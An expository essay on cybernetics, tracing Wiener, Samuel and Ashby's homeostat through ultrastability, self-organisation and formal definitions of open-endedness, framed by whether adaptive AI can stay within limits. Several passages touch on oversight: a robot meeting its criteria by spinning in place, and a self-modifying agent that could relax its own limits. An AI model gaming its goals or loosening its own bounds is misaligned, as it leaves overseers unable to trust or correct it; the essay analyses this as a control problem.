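# Whether a system can be both open-endedly adaptive and predictably bounded

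## The question and the basic ideas of cybernetics

Animals, firms and learning computer programs change their behaviour as they meet new conditions, and some keep producing behaviour that nobody has seen before. Researchers in cybernetics, the science of control and communication in animals and machines, have long asked whether anyone can guarantee in advance that such a system will stay within stated limits. The question has since become a practical one in artificial intelligence (AI).

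Suppose a company wants to put a learning program in charge of a bottle factory because the program will find ways of scheduling furnaces, shifts and orders that no engineer there has thought of. Before it hands over the controls, the company also needs to know that no furnace will ever exceed its safe temperature and that the warehouse will never fill with bottles nobody has ordered. If the engineers could list everything the program might do, they could check the list, but they would hardly need the program. If they can't, they need some other way to guarantee these limits, and it is not obvious what that would be.

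### Early statements of the problem

Turing (1950) proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, instead of programming an adult mind directly. Its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. Turing contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. He added, without proof, that learnt processes never give complete certainty of result, because if they did, nobody could unlearn them. This is already part of the conflict between adaptability and predictability, since whatever leaves a habit open to revision also leaves some doubt about whether it will hold.

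The same paper has the beginnings of a remedy. Turing considered a reasoning machine with no built-in protection against a certain kind of logical fallacy, and argued that it need not commit the fallacy, any more than people are bound to fall over unfenced cliffs. Its teacher can give it an instruction that works like "Do not go too near the edge." It is less clear how well such an instruction would replace built-in protection, since further teaching might change the instruction.

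Ten years later, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) put the conflict more bluntly. Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, compared the owner of an intelligent machine to a slaveholder who wants a slave clever enough to help and docile enough to obey. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," he wrote. His support for this claim is thin. He supposes that clever Greek slaves must often have steered their duller Roman masters, an analogy that doesn't show how much subservience is compatible with a given level of intelligence.

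The checkers program that Wiener described is better evidence. The program, developed at IBM, scored each legal move by adding up weighted factors, such as the pieces it would gain and their mobility, and played the move with the highest score. From time to time it stopped playing, reviewed the record of past games, and looked for the weights that best matched the games won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that such machines escape the fully effective control of their makers. His conclusion is fair for strategy, but the program still chose only among legal moves. In this small case, its maker could know that it would never make an illegal move without being able to foresee a single game.

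Wiener's argument about time has held up better. He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but argued that they may not do so until long after it has finished acting. Human control works by feedback, in which the result of an action becomes an input to whatever chooses the next action. Without that feedback, strength does not help. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves and still be unable to stand, because the patient gets no signals from the muscles and tendons about the body's position. An operator with a working off switch has much the same problem if the machine runs too fast for the operator to see when to use it. Wiener gives the example of a factory owner who has programmed the factory for maximum output and may be bankrupted by an overfull warehouse before he learns that production should have stopped six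 months earlier.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written the checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces part of it, with cuts. There Samuel argues that a machine has no will and that, unless it malfunctions, it puts out only what people have put in. He says that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or are derived from them by rules the programmer set.

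Samuel was right about where the behaviour comes from, but knowing the origin of a behaviour is not always enough to predict it. The rules of arithmetic fix every digit of a long product, yet a person still has to do the multiplication to learn the digits. Samuel wrote the rules by which the checkers program derived its weights, and it still beat him. Wiener had opened his article by attacking this slogan because people wrongly take it to mean that they can step in and change a machine's course at any time.

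Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified", citing the good computers had done. That record counts against Wiener's alarm about the machines of those decades, but not against the argument about speed. Samuel also recalled that Wiener had been quite calm about computers in 1952, partly because he thought them too limited to be dangerous, and that later hardware had far exceeded what Wiener could have foreseen.

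### States, machines and parameters

Words like "control", "intention" and "subservience" mean different things to different readers, which is one reason Wiener and Samuel could misunderstand each other. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out definitions precise enough to reason with. *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) examines how a nervous system can be a mechanism and still adapt, and describes the homeostat, a machine Ashby built to show how. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) sets out a general theory of regulation, including the law of requisite variety, which limits what any regulator can achieve. The definitions that follow come mainly from the later book.

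A variable is any feature that can take different values, such as a temperature or an angle. A state is a well-defined condition that an observer would recognise if it occurred again. Observers usually describe a state by listing the value of every variable at one moment. Ashby used "system" to mean the list of variables, not the physical object, because any object has endlessly many variables and an observer has to pick some of them.

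Whether a system can be predicted depends on which variables are recorded. Suppose an experimenter pulls a 40-centimetre pendulum 30° to one side, lets go, and records its angle every quarter of a second. The readings are 30°, 10° and −24°. The experimenter then releases the pendulum from rest at 10°, and a quarter of a second later it is at 3°. The 10° reading was followed by different angles because the pendulum was moving at that point in the first run and at rest in the second. If the experimenter records angular velocity as well as angle, each state has exactly one successor. Ashby called a system a determinate machine if, in fixed surroundings, its present state determines its next state.

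A toy example shows how such a machine runs. Two coins lie on a table, and Ashby's small niece always changes two heads to tail-head, head-tail to two tails, and two tails to two heads, but leaves tail-head alone. The pair of coins has four states. If it starts at head-tail, it moves to two tails, then to two heads, then to tail-head. It stays there because tail-head is a state of equilibrium.

Stability, in the sense that matters most for bounds, belongs to sets of states. A set is stable if no step leads out of it. The set made up of two heads and tail-head is stable, because both of its members lead to tail-head. The set made up of two tails and tail-head is not, because two tails leads to two heads. (Engineers also call a system stable when it returns to its resting state after a push, which is a related idea but a different one.)

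A parameter is a condition that stays constant while the machine runs and determines which rule of succession the machine follows. A machine with a three-position switch has three ways of behaving, and the switch setting is the parameter. Ashby insisted on distinguishing changes of state from changes of rule. A boy working a toy crane moves it from state to state under one rule, but if he takes it apart and builds a lorry from the pieces, he changes the rule itself.

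Turing had presented the same distinction as a paradox. A machine's rules should describe how it will react whatever happens to it, so it seems that learning could not change them. He answered that the full rules never change, and that learning alters only lesser rules "claiming only an ephemeral validity". In Ashby's vocabulary, learning changes parameters. An observer who adds those parameters to the list of variables has a machine with a single fixed rule. In this sense, a learning program without random elements is as determinate as a clock. This is of little help to the bottle company, whose engineers may face far too many variables to follow. Turing also thought it wise to include a random element in a learning machine.

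### Regulation and variety

The simplest regulated system in Ashby's book is a water-bath with a thermostat meant to keep the water between 36° and 37°C. A disturbance is anything that threatens to drive the outcome away from what is wanted, such as added cold water, a draught across the surface, or a cold object put in the bath. The temperature is the essential variable, the quantity that must stay within limits for the system to survive or count as working. The range from 36° to 37° is the acceptable set, which Ashby wrote as η (eta). The regulator, here the thermostat and its heater, acts to keep the outcome in that set despite the disturbances. It works by feedback, since the water's temperature determines whether the heater is on.

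Many systems have several essential variables. For an automatic pilot they are yaw, pitch and roll, and the acceptable set contains the positions in which all three are within limits. The disturbances are gusts, passengers walking about and uneven engine thrust.

Ashby compared regulators using variety, the number of distinguishable states that something can take. The niece's two coins have a variety of four. Variety is often given in bits, where one bit is the variety of a single yes-or-no choice and *N* states amount to log₂ *N* bits, so the coins have 2 bits. Bits are convenient because they add when independent parts are combined, whereas the numbers of states multiply. In one of Ashby's exercises, an insect faces ten dangers, each of which may or may not be present in any given second, independently of the others. That makes 2¹⁰ or 1,024 possible situations, which is 10 bits.

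Variety can shrink as a machine runs. If an observer does not know how the coins started, four states are possible. After the niece's first round there are three, after the second there are two, and after the third only tail-head is left, so the variety has fallen from 2 bits to 0. A regulator similarly reduces the variety of an essential variable. Suppose that, left alone, the water could end up at any of 32 distinguishable temperatures (5 bits), and that only two of them are acceptable (1 bit). The thermostat has to keep the other 4 bits of variety from reaching the water's temperature.

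Ashby turned this into a test for a buyer choosing between two water-baths. The buyer runs both for a day under similar disturbances and compares their temperature records. The worse bath's record shows when cold objects went in, while the better bath's is nearly flat and gives no information about what happened to it. In Ashby's account, a good regulator blocks the flow of variety from the disturbances to the essential variables.

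A system can protect itself from disturbances in very different ways. A tortoise's shell absorbs bites and blows. A fencer wears no armour, watches the opponent closely, and meets each attack with a matching movement. The fencer's eyes, arms and feet move constantly, and if the defence succeeds, the fencer's blood volume stays about where it would have been without a duel. Likewise, a driver on a winding lane turns the wheel a great deal to keep the distance to the verge almost constant. Activity and constancy are compatible here because the variables that change are not the ones that stay constant. In the bottle factory, likewise, a steady furnace temperature does not by itself require a steady production schedule.

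### Survival as staying inside a set

The same vocabulary gives an exact meaning to survival. Ashby took a mouse trying to escape from a cat. The mouse can be in many states, *M*₁ to *M*ₙ. It may crouch or run, be warmer or cooler, have two ears or one, and still be a living mouse. In other states it has lost its head, or is in four separate pieces. Suppose that the living states are the first *k* on the list, and write *C* for the operation of the cat, so that *C*(*M*ᵢ) is the state in which a mouse that began in *M*ᵢ ends up. The mouse has survived if *C*(*M*ᵢ) is one of the first *k* states. A mouse so skilled that it always survives satisfies the condition

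*C*(*M*ᵢ) ∈ {*M*₁, …, *M*ₖ} for every *i* from 1 to *k*.

This is the same as the stability of a set, since no step leads out of it. If there are ten states and the first five are living, *C*(*M*₃) = *M*₅ is survival, *C*(*M*₃) = *M*₈ is death, and *C*(*M*₈) = *M*₄ would be a return to life.

Bounds on a machine can take the same form. The bottle company lists the states of its factory, marks those in which every furnace is below its safe temperature and the unsold stock is below some limit, and requires that no step lead from a marked state to an unmarked one. The program can then do anything inside the marked set, but people have to decide which states to mark. Ashby acknowledged that we restrict the words "living mouse" to certain states for reasons of practice and convenience. The company will find it much easier to agree on a furnace temperature than on how many unsold bottles are too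 many.

In principle, the condition can be checked simply by going through the living states one at a time and confirming that the cat's attack never leads out of them. But *C* depends on how the mouse reacts as well as on what the cat does. If the mouse learns a new way to dodge, *C* changes, perhaps for the better, and the earlier check no longer applies.

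## How an ultrastable system adapts

Some machines can do part of this checking themselves as they run. An ultrastable system, as Ashby called it in *Design for a Brain*, changes how it behaves whenever an essential variable gets too close to its limits, and stops changing once its behaviour keeps the variable inside them. Its designer doesn't need to know which behaviour will work, and for the same reason usually can't predict which one the system will end up with.

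### Two feedback loops

Ashby's standard example was a kitten meeting a fire for the first time. The kitten may walk almost into the fire, spit at it, dab at it with a paw, or crouch and stalk it. With experience, it learns to sit where the fire warms it without burning it.

Two feedback loops could produce this change. The fast loop runs all the time, as the kitten's movements alter how much heat reaches its skin and the heat alters its next movements. The slow loop acts only when an essential variable, such as skin temperature, passes a critical value. It then changes a parameter in the kitten's nervous system, so the kitten reacts to heat by a different rule. The diagrams of Di Paolo (2006) in *A framework for adaptive behaviour* show the fast loop passing through the senses and muscles, and the slow loop running from the essential variables to the parameters behind the animal's reactions.

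The slow loop changes the system's rule by changing a parameter, but it doesn't select a good value. The system improves only because the changes stop once a rule keeps it away from critical states. Ashby traced this process for a system with two variables, which he drew as a point moving on a plane inside a boundary of critical states. Under the first rule, the point reaches the boundary and a parameter jumps. Under the second, it reaches another part of the boundary and a parameter jumps again. The third rule has a resting place inside the boundary, but it moves the point further out from its current position, so a parameter jumps once more. The fourth rule brings the point back inside to a resting place. The point meets no more critical states, so the fourth rule stays.

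The system can therefore discard a rule that would have worked from a different starting point. It can also keep a poor rule, such as one that brings the point to rest right beside the fence. Ashby argued that ordinary knocks would get rid of such a rule, because a small push would send the point over the fence and restart the search. Over time, the rules that last are those that keep the point well inside the fence.

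Di Paolo asks how an essential variable can go out of bounds without killing the animal, and in what sense it is essential if it can. Ashby's design partly answers this by placing the critical values some way inside the limits that the animal can survive. An ultrastable system then has an inner boundary, which it crosses whenever a trial fails, and an outer one, which it must never cross. Crossing the inner boundary makes the system try a new rule, but there is no guarantee that this rule, or the one after, will turn the variable back before it reaches the outer boundary. That depends on how wide the margin is and how fast the variable is moving toward the outer boundary, and the mechanism cannot react in time to a sudden lethal change.

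### The homeostat

To test this reasoning, Ashby built the homeostat. It has four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet on top, and its main variables are the angles of the four magnets from their central positions. A wire on each magnet dips into a trough of water with an electrode at each end, and picks up a voltage that depends on the magnet's angle. The unit turns this voltage into a current roughly proportional to the angle and sends it to the other three units and back to itself, so each magnet's position affects the movement of all four.

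Capehart (1967), in *Digital Simulation of the Homeostat Modified to Show Memory and Learning*, wrote the fast loop as four equations of the form

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ₁*x*₁ + *a*ᵢ₂*x*₂ + *a*ᵢ₃*x*₃ + *a*ᵢ₄*x*₄,

where *x*ᵢ is the angle of magnet *i*, and the coefficient *a*ᵢⱼ gives the direction and strength of magnet *j*'s push on it. As long as the coefficients stay fixed, they alone determine whether the magnets return to the centre or run away from it. The starting angles make no difference.

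The slow loop changes the coefficients. When a magnet swings to about 45° from the centre, its current becomes strong enough to close a relay. The relay starts a stepping switch, which moves to a new position every two or three seconds until the magnet comes back. Each unit's switch has 25 positions, and Ashby took the values wired to them from a published table of random numbers. The four switches have 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations.

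Ashby began with a single unit connected only to itself, described by the equation d*x*/d*t* = *ax*. If *a* is negative, the magnet returns to the centre after a push, and if *a* is positive, it moves away faster and faster. With the unit stable, he reversed the polarity of the connection, which made *a* positive. The magnet ran past its critical angle, the switch moved one step, and the new value happened to be stable. When he reversed the polarity again, the switch went through three unstable values before it reached a stable one.

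Ashby then connected two units so that each pushed on the other. He controlled one of the two effects, and a stepping switch controlled the other. When he reversed his, the pair became unstable, and the first new switch position restored stability by reversing the other effect. When he reversed his again, it took three switch changes to restore stability. Ashby had not wired in any instruction to answer one reversal with another, but a reversed effect was what could stop the magnets from running away.

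In the most revealing test, he added a complication that he had not thought of until the machine was finished. While three units were running and stable, he joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they could move only together. The machine became unstable, its switches moved, and it reached a new stable setting with the fibre in place. When he gently lifted the fibre away, the machine became unstable again because its new setting depended on the fibre.

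In the test, the homeostat coped with a constraint that no one had planned for, which an ordinary regulator might well have failed to do. But an inspector who found it stable with the fibre attached would have been wrong to expect it to be stable without the fibre. In Ashby's account, the final setting is stable in conjunction with all the surrounding conditions, including those that everybody takes for granted.

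### What the designer has to specify

An automatic pilot keeps an aeroplane level by moving the ailerons, the hinged flaps that make it roll. If a mechanic connects them backwards, the automatic pilot responds to a small roll to the right by rolling the plane further to the right, and continues "to the very end", as Ashby put it. A homeostat connected backwards also increases the roll at first. Once the roll passes the critical angle, however, its switches change settings until one brings the plane level. From then on, it corrects disturbances as an ordinary automatic pilot would.

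Ashby concluded that it would be safe to connect an ultrastable autopilot to a plane's ailerons at random. This overstates the safety, because every failed trial tips the plane to the critical angle, and the autopilot may need many trials to find a setting that works. An ultrastable autopilot is still better than an ordinary one that is miswired, but worse than one that is wired correctly, which needs no trials.

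The advantage grows with the size of the system. To make an ordinary linear system of *n* variables stable, a designer has to adjust at least *n* parameters together, so a system of a thousand variables needs at least a thousand correct adjustments. For an ultrastable system of the same size, Ashby counted about six things to specify:

1. The system and its environment together form a determinate machine.
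2. The system is active.
3. It has defined essential variables.
4. It has parameters that change in steps.
5. The critical states of those parameters are all similar.
6. The critical states stand in the right relation to the limits of the essential variables.

These six are rules rather than individual settings. The rule that all the critical states are similar needs to be stated only once, even though it may cover thousands of parts. Ashby thought that genes might specify a brain in this way.

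Much of the designer's influence over the result comes from the critical values and how the system measures the world. In Ashby's numerical example, an ultrastable system keeps its variables between 0 and 10, and a sensor reports an outside quantity *a* to it as 5*a* − 20. The system will settle on behaviour that holds *a* between 4 and 6, because only those values give readings between 0 and 10. If someone changes the sensor so that it reports 5*a* + 5, the system will hold *a* between −1 and 1 instead. The designer can therefore change the system's goal without touching its switches or knowing what they are doing. A faulty sensor can also change the goal. If the bottle factory's thermometers read low, an ultrastable controller will hold the furnaces too hot.

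### One system under two descriptions

Ashby showed that whether the homeostat changes its own laws depends on which variables an observer records.

If the observer records all eight variables (the four magnet angles and the four switch positions), the homeostat is a determinate machine with a single permanent law. Under that law, a unit's switch moves when its magnet passes about 45°. Described this way, the homeostat does not differ essentially from an ordinary stable machine such as the correctly wired autopilot.

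Suppose the observer records only the magnets. They follow one law for a while, then, with no visible cause, another, perhaps several more, and finally one under which they are stable. The observer sees a machine reorganising itself until it works. As with the pendulum, the record leaves out variables that matter, here the switch positions.

Ashby used this to settle an old dispute about whether a machine can be determinate and still change spontaneously. He argued that both sides can be right, because people who call an animal determinate mean all its variables, while people who call it spontaneous mean only the main ones. In a 1962 paper, Ashby denied that any system strictly organises itself. Goldstein, in an introduction to that paper titled *Principles of the self-organizing system*, traces the homeostat's novelty to its randomised upper level and not to any inborn power of change.

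A system's behaviour can be hard to foresee even when it follows a permanent law. Ashby imagined a man who adopts a new way of behaving ten times a second, day and night, for seventy years, and never repeats one. Thirty-five two-position switches would be enough to produce them all, since 2³⁵ is about 34 billion. An engineer could list every switch and still be unable to examine every rule they allow.

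An observer who cannot see the switches can still make a weaker prediction. The homeostat will never settle with a magnet beyond its critical angle, because a switch keeps moving for as long as a magnet stays there. However, a magnet may pass that angle before the machine settles, and the search may never end.

### Memory and search time

Ashby acknowledged that the homeostat fails completely until it succeeds completely, whereas a puppy gradually becomes steadier on its legs. He also acknowledged that it does not normally retain earlier adaptations, unlike a child, who can learn two times three without forgetting two times two. If the homeostat adapts to environment A, then to environment B, and then returns to A, it has to start again because adapting to B erased its adjustment to A.

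An ultrastable system can get around its lack of memory by finding a single setting that suits both environments. Ashby reversed one of the machine's connections by hand from time to time, and the second new switch position happened to be stable with the connection either way round, so the machine kept it. He compared this to the way a snake moves, which works both in undergrowth and in water.

The trouble is that such settings soon become extremely rare. Suppose that any given setting has a one in ten chance of being stable in any given environment, and that these chances are independent. The chance that it is stable in all of *N* environments is then 1 in 10^*N*. The average search time is proportional to the inverse of that chance, so if one environment takes a second, *N* environments take

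*t* = (1/10) · 10^*N* seconds.

The system takes 100 seconds to adapt to three environments and about 3.2 billion centuries to adapt to twenty. Ashby himself concluded that the principle guarantees only that the system will keep a stable setting once it has one, which is much less than it seems to guarantee.

A suitable setting may also not exist. At the same odds, about four of the homeostat's 390,625 combinations would suit five environments, and probably none would suit six. Ashby quoted the zoologist Jennings, who had watched a single-celled pond animal try one reaction after another to escape a cloud of carmine grains. Jennings wrote that such changes eventually bring relief "provided such a condition exists". A homeostat without a suitable setting would keep switching indefinitely.

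Ashby's remedy was to divide the system into partly independent subsystems. Suppose each of *N* variables has a chance *p* of becoming stable in any second. If all of them must become stable in the same second, the average wait is 1/*p*^*N* seconds. If they can become stable one after another, and each stays stable, the wait is *N*/*p* seconds. If they work independently and in parallel, it is of the order of 1/*p* seconds. For a thousand variables and a chance of one half, the first wait is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries, the second is about 33 minutes, and the third is only seconds. (Ashby printed 8 minutes and half a second for the last two, apparently because he multiplied by *p* instead of dividing by it, but this hardly affects the contrast.) A crystal also grows piecemeal. Its billions of molecules would never fall into place at once, but each can join without waiting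 for the others.

Division also gives the system a kind of memory, because a subsystem that has found a stable setting keeps it while the others search. But adaptation in one part no longer carries over to the others. In an experiment that Ashby cites, the zoologist Parker fed one side of a sea anemone's mouth alternately with meat and with filter paper soaked in meat juice. After eight or ten trials, the tentacles on that side rejected the paper, but those on the other side still accepted it and had to be trained separately. Completely separate parts also cannot handle tasks that need coordination. A learner driver, for example, has to steer and change gear without letting either action disrupt the other. Ashby therefore looked for systems whose parts are independent at some times and connected at others.

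### What later simulations found

Ashby estimated search time from probability theory, not from experiments with larger machines. Capehart simulated homeostats with up to ten variables on an IBM computer. In one task, the system had to remain stable when the program reversed a feedback connection. In the other, one variable had to move in the opposite direction to another.

| Task | Variables | Runs | Runs that adapted | Average changes of setting |
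|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed feedback | 2 | 10 | 9 | 1.22 |
| Reversed feedback | 4 | 10 | 6 | 6.17 |
| Reversed feedback | 7 | 5 | 2 | 20.30 |
| Opposite movement | 4 | 9 | 6 | 2.83 |
| Opposite movement | 7 | 5 | 2 | 7.50 |
| Opposite movement | 10 | 9 | 0 | – |

The nine failed runs with ten variables used more than 17 hours of computing. The runs are too few to establish an exponential law, but the trend is the one Ashby predicted. The averages presumably cover only the runs that succeeded, so they understate the slowdown.

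In all of these runs except the few with two variables, Capehart had also made each variable's feedback to itself negative, so that the variable tended to return to the centre on its own. When he let the signs of these terms vary at random in four-variable systems, only one of nine runs adapted on the first task and none of nine on the second. Random search worked tolerably well only after the designer had made most of the system stable by hand. This could count as one more rule on Ashby's list, though an important one.

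Capehart also gave the simulated homeostat a memory. It stored each successful set of coefficients and tried the stored sets before searching at random. Starting with an empty memory, it adapted to 13 of 20 inputs from memory and 3 by trial and error, and failed on 4. After some training, it adapted to 18 of 20 new inputs from memory. But Capehart had to sort the inputs into four classes in advance so that the program would search the right part of its memory. *Associative Memory for Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) takes up the same problem, treating the homeostat as a machine with a fast and a slow clock and building a memory that rewires itself when it fails and merges stored patterns that have become redundant.

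Stefano Franchi's *Homeostats for the 21st Century?* (2013) reports simulations that confirm Ashby's overall results, although Ashby's claims about adaptation "need to be slightly weakened". A commentary, *Interpreting Ashby*, warns against treating the homeostat as Ashby's final position or as an adequate model of the brain.

A homeostat controlling a robot can also reach stability through trivial behavior. In *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*, Battle (2015) used a two-unit homeostat to control a wheeled robot that had to stay within range of a lamp. If the light became too dim or a motor stuck at its limit, the program chose new random connections. It checked every three seconds and counted a setting as stable if it lasted a minute. The robot found many stable settings, but in many of them it just spun on the spot, which keeps the light constant. In a more interesting one,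 it circled the lamp in reverse about every 6.7 seconds. Battle also programmed a separate routine to bring the robot back whenever it strayed too far, so the random search did not have to keep it in range on its own.

The spinning robot had met every condition its designer had set. An ultrastable system stops at the first behaviour that keeps its essential variables in range. Whether that behaviour is useful depends on how closely those variables are tied to what the designer wants. Pitonakova built a robot controller from ultrastable cells that rewired themselves at random to stay within their own limits, with no reference to the robot's overall goal. The robot did come to avoid obstacles, collect minerals and recharge, though only "to certain extents".

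An ultrastable system can adapt better when someone ties the desired behavior to internal stability beforehand. Di Paolo evolved simulated robots to approach a light while keeping the activity of their artificial neurons within bounds. When he swapped their left and right sensors, the neurons' activity went out of bounds, their connections began to change, and in time the robots approached the light again. *When can activity dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit level dynamic properties* (2025) examines when such recovery happens in simulated circuits that must produce a particular rhythm. A slow loop adjusts each circuit to keep its average activity within a target range, without measuring the rhythm. Whether the rhythm returns after a disturbance depends on whether the loop comes to rest at settings that produce it.

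## What "open-ended" and "predictably bounded" mean

The homeostat can surprise its builder, but its settings always come from 390,625 combinations that the builder wired in. Researchers who call a system open-ended usually mean something stronger, though they disagree about what. "Predictably bounded" is equally vague, since it could mean anything from an exact forecast to a small chance of failure.

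### Grades of adaptivity

Even "adaptation" has more than one meaning. *Some commentary on Ashby's cybernetics* (Berrisford, 2019) quotes Ashby's example of shivering. An animal that shivers in the cold is adapting by using a mechanism it already has, but biologists also call the evolution of that mechanism adaptation. A thermostat adapts only in the first sense, turning the heater on and off under the same rule for as long as it lasts.

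Systems that do more than this differ in how much of themselves they can change:

| What the system can change | Example | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Only its state | A thermostat | Its rule |
| Its rule, within a fixed repertoire | The homeostat | The repertoire, and the conditions for switching |
| Its repertoire, using material from outside | A language model with frozen weights that saves notes and programs for later use | The way it learns |
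| The way it learns | An agent that rewrites its own learning procedure | Its essential variables |
| Its essential variables | An agent that can also rewrite its own limits and goals | Nothing that the agent itself can reach |

A language model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they are frozen when training ends. On its own, a frozen model is like the thermostat, because it applies one rule to whatever text it receives. However, earlier text in a conversation affects how it responds to later text, much as a switch setting affects how the homeostat responds to a push. If the operator also lets the model save files and reread them, its repertoire can grow without any change to its weights. An overseer therefore can't conclude from unchanged weights that the model's behaviour is unchanged.

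Some researchers call a system open-ended only if it can go beyond a fixed repertoire. According to *A Matter of Time* (2026), a fixed dynamical system may follow many paths but stays within a predefined space of possibilities, whereas a strongly open-ended one alters the rules that determine which states it can reach. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) similarly separates improving within a fixed language, for example by making better predictions, from constructing a new language with distinctions that do not follow from the old one. Its theorem assumes an unlimited source of novelty. No finite physical system can be such a source, so either the assumption fails for real systems or the novelty comes from outside the individual.

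The case in the last row of the table is the hardest to bound, because a system that can change its own essential variables can end any search by relaxing its limits until its present behaviour is acceptable. If a homeostat could reset its critical angle to one that its magnets never reach, it would stop switching without having corrected anything. An overseer of such a system needs a measure of success that the system cannot change.

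### Ashby's argument that no machine organises itself

The higher grades seem to require a machine that changes its own rule. *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (2019) credits Ashby with coining the term "self-organizing system" in 1947, to show that a strictly deterministic machine could bring about a change in its own organisation. By 1962 he was arguing that, strictly speaking, no machine can. An online notebook, *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, summarises his argument, which runs as follows:

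1. A machine's organisation is the rule that takes each present state to the next state.
2. To organise itself, a machine would have to change this rule.
3. If the change depends only on the machine's own state, the rule has not really changed. "Follow *f* in these states and *g* in those" is itself a single, permanent rule.
4. If the change depends on an input from outside, the rule does change, but the machine has not changed it by itself.
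5. If we count the source of the input as part of the machine, the enlarged machine again has a single, permanent rule.

The same argument is short in symbols. Let *x* be the state of the part that seems to organise itself, and let *p* be a parameter that determines its rule. At each step,

*x* becomes *f*(*x*, *p*), and *p* becomes *h*(*x*, *p*).

As with the homeostat, the rule seems to change only to an observer who leaves *p* out of the record.

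Berrisford (2017), in *More on self-organisation varieties*, quotes Ashby's conclusion that a machine *S* can appear self-organising only if it is coupled to another machine, and that *S* can then be self-organising "within the whole". In the homeostat, *S* is the set of magnets and the other machine is the set of switches. Berrisford's own example is a pair of tennis players who stop their match, agree on a new rule and start again. While they negotiate, they are taking part in a different system, which sets the rules of the match. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Self-Organizing System* reports that Ashby came to apply the term "self-organising" to an organism and its environment taken together.

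Ashby's argument is valid, but it depends heavily on the definition in its first step. The notebook's author doubts that most people mean this kind of change when they talk about self-organisation. Gershenson and Heylighen show in *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?* that the same system can appear to be organising or disorganising itself, depending on how finely an observer describes it. Ashby's argument also doesn't make a self-modifying program less surprising to its users.

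A program may rewrite its own text many times, but the processor runs every version under the same instruction set. Engineers can therefore look for a bound by treating the text as part of the state. This gives them one fixed rule, and they can ask whether any step of that rule leads out of a given set of states. Answering that question is much harder than posing it, and they may not be able to. If the program also learns from the world, the fixed rule has to include the part of the world it learns from, and nobody has a complete description of that.

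### Definitions of open-endedness

*Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation* (Adams, Zenil and colleagues, 2016) also treats coupling as essential. It starts from the fact that an isolated deterministic machine with *N* states must return to an earlier state within *N* steps, because by then it has no new states left. From there it repeats what it did before. The longest it can go without repeating is its Poincaré recurrence time.

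They then divide a system into an "organism" and an "environment" that can change the organism's rule. The organism is open-ended if it meets two conditions:

- **Unbounded evolution:** its sequence of states, or of rules, goes on without repeating for longer than the recurrence time of an isolated system of the same size.
- **Innovation:** no isolated system of that size, under any fixed rule, could produce its sequence of states.

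In one of their examples, an organism with six states goes through 3, 5, 6, 6, 4, 1, 2, 5, 6, 4 and so on. State 6 leads to 6 the first time and to 4 the next, which could not happen under one fixed rule. The sequence leaves out the environment, which also affects the next state, just as the pendulum record left out speed.

Adams and colleagues tested the definition on cellular automata. Each organism was a row of three to seven cells containing 0 or 1, and each cell's next value depended on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules of this kind. The researchers compared three ways of changing the rule as the organism ran. The table gives the percentage of sampled runs that were open-ended:

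| What changed the rule | 3 cells | 5 cells | 7 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment alone | 42.47 | 10.43 | 0.7 |
| Random flips | 7.42 | 2.76 | 0.00047 |
| The organism's own state and rule, with an environment of equal size | 0.02 | 3.41 | 1.06 |
| The same, with an environment 2.5 times as large | 28.14 | 8.64 | 5.34 |

They concluded that only organisms whose own state helps to change their rule remain open-ended as they grow. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from only five small sizes and the percentages rise and fall unevenly. The innovation condition was also easy to meet, since more than 99% of the runs met it when the environment alone or random flips changed the rule.

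An organism of seven cells has only 2⁷ = 128 states, and it never leaves them. In this definition "unbounded" describes how long the sequence of states runs before it repeats, so an organism can be unbounded and still stay inside a small, known set of states forever. A seven-cell organism, its rule and a seven-cell environment together have 2⁷ × 2⁸ × 2⁷ states, or about 4.2 million, so the whole system must repeat within that many steps if nothing in it is random.

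Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness relative to an observer. The system produces a series of artefacts, such as designs, proofs or ways of playing a game. An observer who has seen the artefacts up to time *t* tries to predict the one at a later time *T*, and ℓ(*t*, *T*) measures the error. With E standing for the average over any randomness, the system is open-ended for that observer if it is both novel and learnable:

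- **Novelty:** for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a *T*′ > *T* such that E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].
- **Learnability:** for every *T* and all *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

A system is open-ended for an observer if the artefacts it produces are both novel, meaning that some later artefact is always harder to predict, and learnable, meaning that seeing more of the history makes any given artefact easier to predict. A television showing random noise is not novel, because an observer who has learnt the odds has nothing left to learn. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels is not learnable, because seeing the earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next. A series of aircraft designs may be open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse, which can't learn from them.

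By this test, the Go program AlphaGo was open-ended during its training, because it kept finding strategies that expert players had not seen and could learn from. AdA, an agent trained on variants of tasks in a simulated world, was open-ended for only about a month before the novelty levelled off. Hughes and colleagues judged in 2024 that foundation models, large models trained on broad data, were not open-ended, because an observer could in principle finish learning a fixed dataset. They acknowledged that this reasoning is weaker for models that developers retrain on new data, or that can recombine ideas in the text they are working on.

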